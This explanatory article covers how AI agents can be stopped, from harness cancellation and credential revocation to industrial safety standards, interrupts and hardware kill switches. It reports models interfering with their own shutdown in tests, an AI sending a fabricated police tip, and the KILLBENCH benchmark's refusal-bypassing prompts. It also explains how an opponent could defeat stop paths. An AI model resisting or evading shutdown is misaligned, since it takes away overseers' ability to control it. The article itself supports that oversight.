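# Stopping AI systems: hardware interrupts, dead-man switches and graduated shutdown

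## What it takes to stop an AI system

A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping a machine or computer system quickly in an emergency. On a factory saw, it is a red button that cuts power to the motor, and the stop is complete once the blade is still. An AI system has no single part equivalent to the motor. The model runs on chips in one or more buildings, ordinary software elsewhere carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and the results take effect on other people's computers. To stop the system, an operator has to deal with all of these and then check whether they have stopped.

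The EU AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) criticises this wording for not specifying who may press the button, when, and what counts as a safe halt. Stopping AI systems became a mainstream political issue in 2026, after AI agents under test reached the systems of outside organisations. Two members of the US House introduced a kill-switch bill in the week that OpenAI disclosed one such case (Semafor, *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). In September, California governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, nearly two years after he vetoed a bill requiring one (The Indian Express, 2026).

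### The parts of a running service

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. These files stay in storage when the model is not running, and a power cut does not alter them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines.

To run the model, a server loads its weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. The chips then compute output text from input text, a stage engineers call inference. A large service runs many copies of the same model at once. The Indian Express reports that there is no single plug to pull, partly because the service is spread over many data centres, and that these buildings have backup systems to save workloads in an outage. Those systems will also keep the service running if someone tries to stop it just by cutting the power.

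Inference produces only text, so a second piece of software, the agent harness, carries out actions such as opening files or moving money. The model and the harness together make up an agent. The harness runs in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model returns text that names a tool and gives the details needed to run it. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to its record and sends the full record back to the model for the next step.

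In an explainer carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can call another's, much as a play can use an understudy. Nguyen argued that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This applies to a harness that someone has hidden, but a company that runs its harness on its own servers knows where to find it and can stop the system much more easily.

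The harness also holds credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), which other systems accept as proof of permission. These can remain valid after the program that first used them stops. Isolating one machine may therefore not be enough to contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. Participants discussed this problem at a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, according to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

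In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents in training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices call for monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objected that this list omits accounts and tokens, the layer through which a deployed agent acts. The executive has a security business to promote, and the practices do tell operators to revoke credentials once an incident has begun. But an operator who has not kept track of an agent's tokens will have trouble revoking them quickly.

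The last part of the system, and the hardest to reach, consists of the messages, orders and changes that the agent has already sent to computers its operator does not control.

### A payment already on its way

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk notices a wrong account number just after the agent has sent the bank an instruction to pay an invoice. Switching off the agent would not by itself cancel the payment, because the bank already has the instruction.

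Cutting power to the accelerators does the least to stop this payment, though it looks like the most drastic step. The model produces no more text, but the harness runs on a different server. It registers an error and then stops, tries again or calls another model, depending on how its developers wrote it. Ending the harness breaks the loop but does not stop work that the agent has already passed on. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, names three kinds of such work: tasks delegated to other agents, actions scheduled for later, and programs that the agent launched and that now run on their own. According to Lu, a program may also start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, in which case halting the agent triggers new activity.

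The company revokes the agent's bank token. The bank then refuses any new instruction that arrives with it, but an earlier instruction has already passed that check and is waiting in the bank's queue.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, build their argument on a similar case. A controller receives word that cancellation succeeded, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker still completes the job because a queue had already accepted the message. They also simulated the situation in a small software test. An action that was already scheduled went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a run that withdrew the agent's authority only at its source. It failed when the receiving end also had a fence, a last-moment check that rejects anything relying on the withdrawn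 authority. The test was tiny and designed to exhibit the problem, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it does show that an operator can take three sensible steps in a row and still fail to stop the action.

The clerk needs to telephone the bank. How much the call can achieve depends on whether the payment has passed what Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, calls the commit point, the moment after which a tool can no longer take its action back. One of Khan's examples is the request that captures a payment. The bank can drop the instruction before that moment, but afterwards the company needs a refund, which is a new transaction.

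### Detect, decide, act, confirm

Any stop passes through four stages. Someone or something detects that the system is misbehaving. A person, or a rule that a person wrote earlier, decides to stop it. The stop path then acts: this is everything between the decision and the moment the system stops, such as the button or signal, the wiring, the controller and the switch (and it should not run through the system it is meant to stop). Finally somebody confirms that the system has in fact stopped. Stop latency is the time from the first sign of trouble to the confirmed stop:

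stop latency = time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to confirm

The clock starts at the first sign, even if nobody is looking at it.

Total stop latency matters more than the speed of the switch. In a hypothetical case, an agent sends ten wrong payments a minute, and the company takes four minutes to notice, ten to decide, one to act and five to confirm. The stop latency is 20 minutes, and the agent sends 150 payments in the first 15. A switch that worked in one second instead of one minute would prevent about ten of those payments, while halving the decision time would prevent 50.

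Detecting a problem can take far longer than every other step in stopping a system. The Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and that the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. A better switch would not have helped. Agent failures may also unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants in the NIST workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Automatic rules therefore have to trigger some stops. They act at once, but will sometimes act when nothing is wrong.

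A working stop button can go unused because someone has to decide to press it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked emergency button without pressing it, though any of them had the right to. He died ten days later. The decision is harder in a data centre, where the switch may shut down much more than the faulty agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the explainer in the Arizona Daily Star that cutting off a single building "could be trivially easy", but he doubts that a company would do it. Every customer in the building would lose service, and the people who control the switch have little reason to use it if they aren't liable for leaving it alone.

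Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems get stopped. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 entries that the study kept. That figure probably overstates the failure rate, because a system stopped before it hurts anyone is unlikely to enter a database of harms. The study is more useful for showing what was missing. Deepfake, fraud and similar cases mostly lacked somebody with clear authority to intervene, while cases in which the system acted physically or as an agent mostly lacked the technical means to stop it.

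The acting stage is often complicated for agents, because the stop controls in common harness software do less than their names suggest. *Airlock* (2026) compares several of these packages. One of them, CrewAI, has time and step limits but no stop command. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, cancelling a run does not stop tools that run synchronously, meaning the program waits for them to finish. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancel request "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

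Khan tested six such packages using small scripted workflows with no AI model, and none fully guaranteed that a pause, a cancellation or a time limit would block every further action. In five of the six, when the workflow paused for human approval of one action, a parallel action went ahead before anyone had responded. With live models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one after another and did not trigger the flaw, so the 215 runs are better read as proof that the failure can occur than as an estimate of how often it will occur in everyday use.

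*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out several conditions for a working stop, even within a single harness: once the harness has accepted the stop, no tool starts, no new request goes to the model, every open request for human approval closes, and the helper agents stop too.

Confirmation is the stage that people skip. A reply of "cancelled" comes from the software that received the command and doesn't prove that the system has stopped. Lu therefore assigns the check to an independent verifier, which looks for running processes, pending tasks and access still in force, and keeps its evidence where the agents cannot change it. When the danger is immediate, the verifier runs its check after the stop so as not to delay it. Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped, and indeterminate. If a remote system doesn't reply, their protocol treats the result as indeterminate and never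 counts a timeout as a success. If the check finds something still running, the operator has to return to the decision stage, which adds to the time it takes to stop the system.

### Pause, suspension, shutdown and destruction

People use the words for stopping an AI system loosely. The runtime software that Khan examined "suspends" a run while the run waits for a human to approve one step. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes providers suspending one customer while service continues for everyone else. The definitions below distinguish measures by what survives them and what it takes to undo them.

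| Measure | What it preserves | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Everything, including work in progress: the loaded model, the harness's record of the task, the credentials | Resume from the same point |
| Suspension | Weights, settings and saved records; some or all users and tasks lose access | Restore access, usually after a review |
| Shutdown | Only what is in storage: weights, logs, saved state | Restart: load the weights, start the harness, issue credentials |
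| Destruction | Nothing of what it destroys, whether every copy of the weights or the equipment itself | None; train the model or build the equipment again |

Even a pause can have side effects. Some harnesses resume by rerunning the interrupted step from its beginning, and Khan found that this can repeat an action taken before the pause. In the supplier example, that would mean a second payment. A single command can also turn a pause into a shutdown. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents inside sandboxes, which are closed environments with limited access to anything outside. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that if an operator deletes a frozen agent's sandbox, the agent cannot resume.

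Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, which Perez recounts, was a suspension as defined in the table. The company cut off all users after a government order. Once it had trained a new filter, it restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. The models stayed in storage throughout.

Operators have good reason to stop an AI system without destroying it. Under the practices from NIST and its partner agencies, operators should preserve weights, intermediate versions and logs as far as an investigation needs them, and test the shutdown mechanism before any restart, the National Law Review reports. The bill in Congress would also require a company to keep the weights after an emergency order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A dangerous model would then still exist as a set of files, and its safety would depend on who can access them.

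### Ordinary shutdown, emergency stop and dead-man switch

An ordinary shutdown is orderly. The system finishes or hands over its work, saves its state and closes its parts in sequence.

An emergency stop sacrifices an orderly shutdown for speed. It can lose work and sometimes damage equipment, and it has to be simple enough for a frightened person to operate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats emergency shutdown separately from slower ways of restricting AI, and describes it as relatively straightforward technically as long as the systems are confined to data centres.

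A dead-man switch stops a system when an expected signal from its overseer ceases, much as a lawnmower cuts out when the user lets go of the handle. Nobody has to notice a fault or decide to stop the system at that moment. The switch can also stop the system when nothing is wrong, just as the mower cuts out if the user's hand slips.

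## Why the stop must not depend on the system being stopped

An operator usually cancels an agent's run by sending a command to the harness, which works only if the harness is functioning properly. An emergency stop is needed when the system doesn't follow commands, so it shouldn't depend on the system to carry it out. The stop path therefore seems to need its own sensors, logic and power.

A stop path depends on the system whenever some step needs the system to do something correctly, such as read a message, run a routine or report its own condition. A program stuck in an endless loop fails to carry out a command just as completely as a program that works against its operator.

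### A signal that the model has to read

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests a stop that works only if the AI agent cooperates. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, puts a written stop signal in a web page and records whether an agent that reads it gives up a harmful task. The method suits a defender such as a website's owner, who has no access to the agent's model or servers and controls only what the agent reads.

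The benchmark contains 550 prompts for harmful web tasks in eight areas, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The researchers worded the prompts to get past a model's refusals, because an agent that refuses at once never reaches the stop signal. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant with its safety training removed. Some agents could also see images, and some had standing instructions to ignore stop signals in web pages.

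The second page each agent opened contained one of four types of signal: a command the researchers wrote by hand, a legal notice, a string of characters that an algorithm optimised to trigger refusals, or a text that an automated search picked because it led models to judge the task illegitimate. To see whether the signals also disrupt legitimate work, the researchers ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2, which completed 79% of them without a signal.

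| Type of signal | Harmful runs halted, average over all agents | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text picked by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates exclude runs in which the model refused before it saw the signal, and they count an agent as halting only if it stopped as soon as it saw the signal. They are upper bounds because the researchers made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the signal, whereas a real agent might never open the page. Each combination of agent and signal had only one run, so small differences mean little.

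Results varied widely around the averages. The text from the automated search halted 98% of runs by image-reading agents on Grok-4.3, the highest rate in the study. The same text halted 16% of runs by agents instructed to ignore such signals, and no other signal did better against them. Safety training was a poor predictor of whether an agent would halt. The Qwen variant stripped of its safety training halted in 39% of runs with the text from the search and in almost none with the legal notice. Gemma4, with its safety training intact, halted less often on average than the stripped variant.

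Even the stop behind the 98% result depends on the model it is meant to stop. The model reads the signal, interprets it and produces the output that ends the run, so the sensor, the logic and the switch are all inside the model. The figure describes how one model responded to one text, and anyone who writes the agent's instructions can change it. On Grok-4.3, this text halted 71% of all runs, but hostile instructions cut that to 31%.

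A website's owner can often do better by rejecting the agent's requests on the site's own server. This works like the last-moment check in Zhu and Wang's test and needs nothing from the agent, though the site must recognise which requests to reject. Lee and colleagues themselves describe written signals as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel for stating what an agent may do.

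### When cooperation fails

Commands to the harness are still useful, because most reasons for stopping an agent are mundane, such as a customer changing an order or a clerk spotting a wrong account number. The harness works in these cases, and a cooperative stop is better because it saves the work in progress. One could argue that if nearly all stops are like this, a second stop path is an expensive precaution against a rare event.

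The fault that makes a stop necessary may also disable the stop. Suppose a bug traps the harness in a loop that sends the same payment again and again, and the harness checks for cancel commands only after the loop finishes. A cancel command will then fail, even if it has worked in a thousand routine cancellations. The success rate in routine use is therefore weak evidence of whether the stop will work in an emergency.

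In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop path that the model cannot reach works the same way whether the trouble comes from a bug, an intruder or the model itself, so its designers don't have to decide which is most likely.

The process industry limits how far designers can rely on a cooperative stop. A chemical plant has a control system, which runs the process from day to day, and usually a separate safety system, which brings the process to a safe state (the condition in which the plant does the least harm) when something goes wrong. Under IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), an international standard for such plants, designers can count an ordinary control system as a safeguard, but only for a less than tenfold reduction in risk. They also can't assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To claim more, they have to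 build the control system to the safety standard. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, but the same treatment would suit a harness's cancel command, which is useful but too weak to be the only safeguard.

### Separate sensors, logic and power

Some parts of the stop path need more separation from the control system than others. The IEC requires the logic to be separate enough that the control system cannot compromise the safety system, though the two may exchange information within that limit. They may also share a valve or a sensor, but if its failure would itself create the emergency, the designers must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, a shared valve that sticks open could both cause overpressure and prevent the safety system from relieving it.

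The standard also normally calls for a manual control, such as a push button, that operates the final valves or switches without going through the safety system's computer. By the same principle, the operator of an AI system with a sophisticated automatic monitor would still need a stop button that works when the monitor has crashed.

A stop path needs its own power supply only if it uses power to stop the machine. Many industrial circuits stop the machine when power is lost, so they need no backup supply. Where equipment needs power to reach the safe state, IEC requires a backup supply and a way to detect that the circuit has broken or lost power.

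The requirement for separate sensors raises the main objection to this argument, which is that an independent switch is of little use if its operators learn about trouble only from the system's own reports. In the supplier example, a clerk who reads only the agent's summary will see "all invoices paid" and leave the switch alone.

The objection is correct, but it extends the argument to detection, since the button is only one part of the stop. The IEC's rules for faults in safety equipment address a similar problem. If safety depends on an operator responding to an alarm, for example by manually closing a valve, the alarm counts as part of the safety system and must be independent of the control system. An alarm used only to call the maintenance crew for a repair may run through the control system.

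For an AI agent, outside evidence could come from records the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's record of payments, traffic logs from network equipment, or readings from the electricity meter on a rack of accelerators. These records contain less information than the agent's own logs. A meter shows that the chips are busy but not what they are computing, and a bank record shows a payment but not that the invoice was false. A chemical plant is easier to monitor because pressure is a single number with a known danger level, and nobody has an equivalent number for an agent's misconduct.

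Operators therefore need the system's own logs, but they can limit how the logs affect decisions about stopping it. They can stop the system when an entry indicates trouble, but they should never let a report that all is well cancel a stop triggered by outside evidence. An independent switch still offers no protection against harm that appears in no outside record until somebody discovers it by other means.

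### How machine builders separate the stop

Factories have had to solve the switching part of this problem for decades. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for emergency stops on most machines. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode, so the machine's normal program cannot block it. It must not, however, impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

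Once someone has triggered the stop, it holds until a person deliberately resets it, and start commands have no effect in the meantime. The reset itself must not start the machine, so that deciding the emergency is over remains separate from deciding to resume work. An AI harness that restarts a task as soon as its connection returns would break this rule.

ISO also requires that a worker be able to press the button without having to consider the consequences. The designers must consider them beforehand and define which section of machinery each button controls. The stop must then finish without creating new hazards or needing further intervention. Vermeer doubts that a company would ever cut off a whole data centre. A switch that did so would fail ISO's requirement, because the person using it would have to weigh the consequences first. Switches that each control a smaller group of machines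 would make the decision easier.

The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it treats the stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not as a substitute for them.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and distinguishes three ways of stopping. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them, using the standard's European designation:

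| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once and comes to rest uncontrolled | Immediate power cut to the accelerators |
| 1 | It keeps power until it has stopped under control, then loses it | Harness closes its tasks, then the machines lose power |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps power | Pause, with the model still loaded |

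The last column is an analogy, since IEC wrote the categories for motors. A clause quoted in a product manual from the motor manufacturer JVL requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency because the motor still has power and only the controller keeps it from moving. Similarly, a paused AI agent stays paused only as long as the software that paused it works.

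Category 1 has a weakness too, because the machine's own controller manages the slowdown. If the final power cut waited for the controller to report that the machine was at rest, a faulty controller could delay it indefinitely. A separate timer prevents this by cutting the power after a fixed interval, whatever the controller reports. The operator of an AI system could likewise give the harness 30 seconds to close its tasks and then cut the power.

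Emergency-stop circuits commonly carry a current that allows the machine to run. Pressing the button opens the circuit, which stops the current, and a switch then cuts the motor's power. A broken wire or a failed power supply has the same effect. Similarly, in some nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the electricity fails, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, because a fault leads to the safe state.

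A fail-safe circuit also produces false trips, which are stops when nothing is wrong. A loose connector, for example, can halt a production line. Too many false trips tempt people to bypass the circuit, so they affect safety as well as cost. IEC's standard for process plants requires designers to specify the highest rate of false trips they will accept, and to state whether each safety function acts by applying power or by removing it. Data centre designers would face the same choice for a switch that cuts off thousands of accelerators.

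### How often an independent stop fails

Even a well-separated stop path can fail. For example, a switch can weld shut, and nobody will notice until somebody tries to use it. Engineers reduce this risk with duplicate channels, each a complete chain of sensor, logic and switch, and with proof tests, which reveal hidden faults so that a technician can repair them.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades the result in four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists them for functions that act only when an emergency calls for them:

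| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In process plants, IEC tells designers to avoid relying on a single level 4 function where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. The best result in KILLBENCH, a 98% halt rate, would correspond to a failure probability of about 0.02, which is within the range for level 1. On average, the best signal failed more than half the time, too often to qualify for even level 1.

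Take a single channel that develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate of one in a million per hour. These are faults that would prevent a stop and give no sign of themselves. A technician tests the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault can appear at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average probability that the channel fails when needed is the rate times the interval, halved:

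0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The channel would fail in about one emergency in 230, which puts it in the range of level 2.

Now add a second channel of the same type, so that either can stop the machine alone. If their faults were entirely unrelated, both would rarely be out of order together. But the channels may share a power supply, a batch of defective parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose that 5% of the dangerous failures are of this kind. The simplified formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, with a test that finds every fault, then gives two terms:

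separate failures: (0.95 × 0.000001 × 8,760)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.000023

common-cause failures: 0.05 × 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.000219

total ≈ 0.00024

The first term contains a square because both channels must fail. The probability of that grows with the square of the time since the last test, so its average over the interval is a third of its final value, which is why the term is divided by three. The second term applies the single-channel formula to the 5% of failures that disable both channels.

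The second channel makes the stop about 18 times as reliable, but roughly 90% of the remaining risk comes from common causes. An engineer who left common causes out of the calculation would get a failure probability of about 0.000026 and place the system in level 4 when it belongs in level 3. A third channel of the same make could add little if the common-cause share stayed at 5%. Halving that share would cut the total failure probability to about 0.00013.

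Testing more often also helps. With a monthly test, a single channel fails with a probability of about 0.00037, close to the figure for two channels tested yearly. An AI operator with one working cut-off switch may therefore find it cheaper to improve reliability by testing that switch every month than by installing another.

The 61508 Association gives a more realistic example, a system that protects a plant from excess pressure with three sensors, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves. The system's probability of failure is about 0.0013. The valves account for about four fifths of this and the electronics for almost nothing. Common causes again make up about 90% of the valves' share, assuming that they cause 10% of valve failures. There are no comparable figures here for switches on AI hardware, but the example is a reason to closely examine the part that physically stops the machine,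 not just the logic that triggers it.

A proof test can also miss faults. In the association's example, the valve test checks whether the valve closes but not whether it leaks once closed, so it detects only 85% of dangerous failures. The association calculates a failure probability of 0.0034 after allowing for imperfect tests of all the parts and a higher share of common-cause failures among the sensors. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it checked that a stop command reaches the control cabinet but never tested whether the cabinet switches off an accelerator.

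### Random faults and deliberate attacks

All these calculations assume that faults occur at random. When a switch wears out has nothing to do with when the stop is needed, and two switches from different factories are unlikely to wear out on the same day. An opponent, whether a human intruder or an AI system that interferes with its own shutdown, can look for a weakness that the channels share and exploit it when someone needs the stop. It could also leave the stop path intact during every proof test. The 5% in the example is the share of random failures with a common cause, and doesn't measure whether an opponent can find a shared weakness. The failure probability of 0.00024 therefore applies only when nobody attacks the system, and against a capable opponent the probability could be close to 1.

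*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes how an intruder can defeat a safety function by blocking its sensor readings or changing the program that responds to them. An intruder can also make dangerous conditions more frequent than the original safety analysis assumed. According to the chapter, IEC 61508 only recommends a threat analysis where an attack is foreseeable and prescribes no particular defence. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, but the chapter concludes that neither standard is sufficient.

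The same chapter gives reasons to distrust claims that two systems are separate. It draws on a Chatham House study of nuclear plants, which found staff charging phones from control-room computers, undocumented internet connections, and factory passwords still in use. Any of these can connect equipment that is separate in the plans. An AI operator would have to look for similar links, such as an administrator account that gives access to both the agent's servers and the stop path's controls.

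Two different safeguards protect against an opponent much better than two copies of the same one. IEC tells designers to consider diversity and physical separation between safeguards. A second AI model that monitors the first may share its blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer. A button wired to a relay lacks the monitor's judgement, but it has no software for an intruder to rewrite.

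Attackers have already targeted industrial stop systems. In 2017, according to the FBI, they used malware called TRITON against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They had designed it for one model of controller with particular firmware, the software built into a device, so a second controller of the same kind could have had the same weakness. A fail-safe response prevented a worse outcome. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the malware tried to reprogram the controllers, a check on their code failed, and the safety system shut the plant down. An internal investigation of the shutdown then uncovered the malware.

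## Interrupts, power cuts and network disconnection

An AI system can be stopped by anything from a signal inside a processor to a red button on the wall of a data hall. Stops close to the chip are fast and affect little else, but most rely on some of the machine's own software. Stops further out rely less on that software but shut down more unrelated work.

In the earlier example, the harness is stuck in a loop that repeats the same payment. It runs on the main processor of an ordinary server, while the model runs on accelerators in other machines.

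### Interrupts

An interrupt is a signal, from a device such as a timer or a network card, that makes a processor leave its current work and run a fixed routine. The processor finishes the instruction it is on, saves its place, looks up the routine's address in a table and jumps there, usually within a few microseconds. When the routine ends, the processor normally returns to its earlier work. To stop that work for longer, the routine has to do something such as end the program or halt the processor.

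An ordinary interrupt is enough to stop the looping harness. Normal programs cannot block interrupts, and a timer interrupts the processor many times a second to return control to the operating system. The operating system can then end the harness, even though it never checks for commands.

This works only while the operating system is working. Its core, the kernel, can mask ordinary interrupts, so the processor holds them back until the kernel unmasks them. Kernels do this constantly for very short periods. If a kernel crashes while interrupts are masked, or an intruder takes it over, the interrupts can stay masked indefinitely.

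A non-maskable interrupt reaches the processor even when other interrupts are masked. Hardware uses it to report serious faults such as memory errors, and administrators can send one to a frozen server to make it save its memory for diagnosis. But the processor still finds the routine that handles the interrupt through a table that the kernel can change. An intruder who controls the kernel could substitute a routine that returns without doing anything, and the payments would continue.

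An interrupt is only as reliable as the routine it starts. If the interrupt is meant for emergencies, designers have to keep that routine where the running software can't alter it, for example in read-only memory or on a separate processor.

### Guillotine's supervisor cores

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a separate processor of this kind. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a layer that controls what another program can reach, intended for AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity. It has no prototype or measurements, and it would need new processors.

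On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the programs it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. They leave traces in shared components such as caches, which a program can sometimes use to work out what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine divides the cores into model cores, which run only the model's code, and supervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. The supervisor cores have their own memory, with no physical connection to the model cores.

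Private control lines run in the other direction and let a supervisor core pause a model core, inspect and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, resume it or power it down. Pausing doesn't rely on a routine on the model core, so the model has no such routine to tamper with. The supervisor can also prevent the model core from creating new executable code or changing its existing code.

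The model can't use any device directly, including a GPU. It writes a request into a shared area of memory and raises an interrupt on a supervisor core, which examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. The model could flood the supervisor core with interrupts, so the hardware limits their rate. If the supervising software fails one of its own checks, or the supervisor cores lose their regular signal from the control console, the system powers down its cores and disconnects its cables.

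Guillotine can pause the main processor's cores, but Mickens and colleagues don't describe how to interrupt a GPU mid-calculation. A GPU would, however, run out of work once the supervisor stopped forwarding requests. Sending every request through a supervisor core would take time. They accept that the design makes a model more expensive to run but give no figures.

Guillotine machines also refuse connections from one another, so that several models can't work together to improve themselves. Taken literally, this rule would prevent an operator from spreading one model over several machines, which is common with the largest models.

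The design also leaves open how to detect misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues mention some possible methods but treat the detector as a black box. The supervisor cores would carry out its verdict even if it were wrong.

### Resetting a processor or an accelerator

A reset forces a processor back to a fixed starting state. The processor immediately stops its current work, including the looping harness, and restarts from its firmware without running any routine that the operating system could have altered.

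The AI system may be running again a few minutes after a processor reset. Many servers launch their usual programs automatically when they start up, and the harness might read its saved record and continue making payments. A reset therefore meets ISO's rule against automatic restarts only if something prevents the server from starting again.

The off-switch also depends on the firmware that loads after a reset. *Designing the Hardware Off-Switch for AI Accelerators*, an article by the electronics design company Promwad, recommends that an accelerator verify its firmware and reject old versions with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could load an old version and use its flaws to bypass the off-switch.

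Resetting the main processor doesn't necessarily stop the accelerators immediately. A GPU works through a queue of commands from the main processor, and if new commands stop arriving, it can finish the queue before going idle. A GPU running a language model usually needs new commands for each piece of text it produces, so it soon runs out of them.

An operator can also reset the GPU, usually within seconds. This clears the loaded weights and any unfinished output from the GPU's memory, but doesn't delete files in storage. Operators usually reset the GPU through its driver, the program that lets the operating system control it, so an intruder who controls the operating system can prevent the reset. A GPU reset would not stop the looping harness, which can repeat a payment without the model.

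### A kill switch on the accelerator

A circuit on the accelerator could stop the chip without help from the driver. Forzani (2026) designed such a circuit in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a senior thesis at Princeton. To stop the model, a trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte trigger. The circuit detects the trigger in data on its way to the GPU's memory and checks it against a secret key stored on the chip, using ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard encryption method. A counter prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded trigger. If the trigger passes these checks, the circuit disables or slows the chip's computing. Software has no interface for bypassing the circuit.

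Forzani wrote the circuit in chip-design code, which describes hardware in enough detail for engineers to simulate it before anyone manufactures it. He added it to two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it authenticated triggers correctly, rejected repeated ones and switched state as intended. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.5 GHz, that is less than a microsecond:

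1,376 ÷ 1,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000092 seconds

The circuit occupies less than one millionth of the GPU's silicon die, so cost and chip area are weak objections to this type of switch.

The microsecond covers only the authentication of a trigger that has already arrived, which is a tiny part of the stop latency.

The thesis doesn't show how the switch would behave on a commercial GPU. A chip in a large AI cluster exchanges data with many others, and disabling it could leave them waiting or make the cluster's software move its work to other chips. Simulations of two open designs can't show whether an attacker with a manufactured chip could extract the key. Only the chip's manufacturer could build the circuit into it.

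The design has another weakness as a safety device, because it stops the chip only if a message arrives. An intruder who controls the server might keep the trigger from reaching the GPU's memory, and a cut cable could have the same effect. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence instead stops when the messages cease.

The trigger is also a toggle, so the same kind of message can turn the chip off or back on. Suppose the monitor sends a trigger, receives no confirmation and sends a new one. If both arrive, the chip could end up running. Separate commands for "off" and "on" would remove this risk.

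*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis from the same month, proposes slowing the GPU instead. Each core of a GPU has a small, fast memory divided into banks that work in parallel. Malek cut various memory resources in a GPU simulator, found that removing banks effectively reduced performance, and designed a mechanism to remove them while the chip is running. The model keeps working, but more slowly. This might give an operator who suspects a problem more time to investigate, though an agent can still send a wrong payment in the meantime.

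### Cutting power to a server or a rack

Most servers in data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board with its own processor and network connection. It runs on standby power even when the rest of the server is off. Engineers call managing a server through this controller out-of-band management, and it lets an operator in another city power off a server whose operating system has frozen.

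Redfish, a common standard for these controllers, distinguishes between a graceful shutdown and a forced power-off. For a graceful shutdown, the controller passes a request to the operating system, which may not respond. A forced power-off cuts the main power, usually within seconds. The server then loses everything in memory, including any weights loaded on its accelerators, but keeps the files on its disks. The operator can switch the server back on through the same controller.

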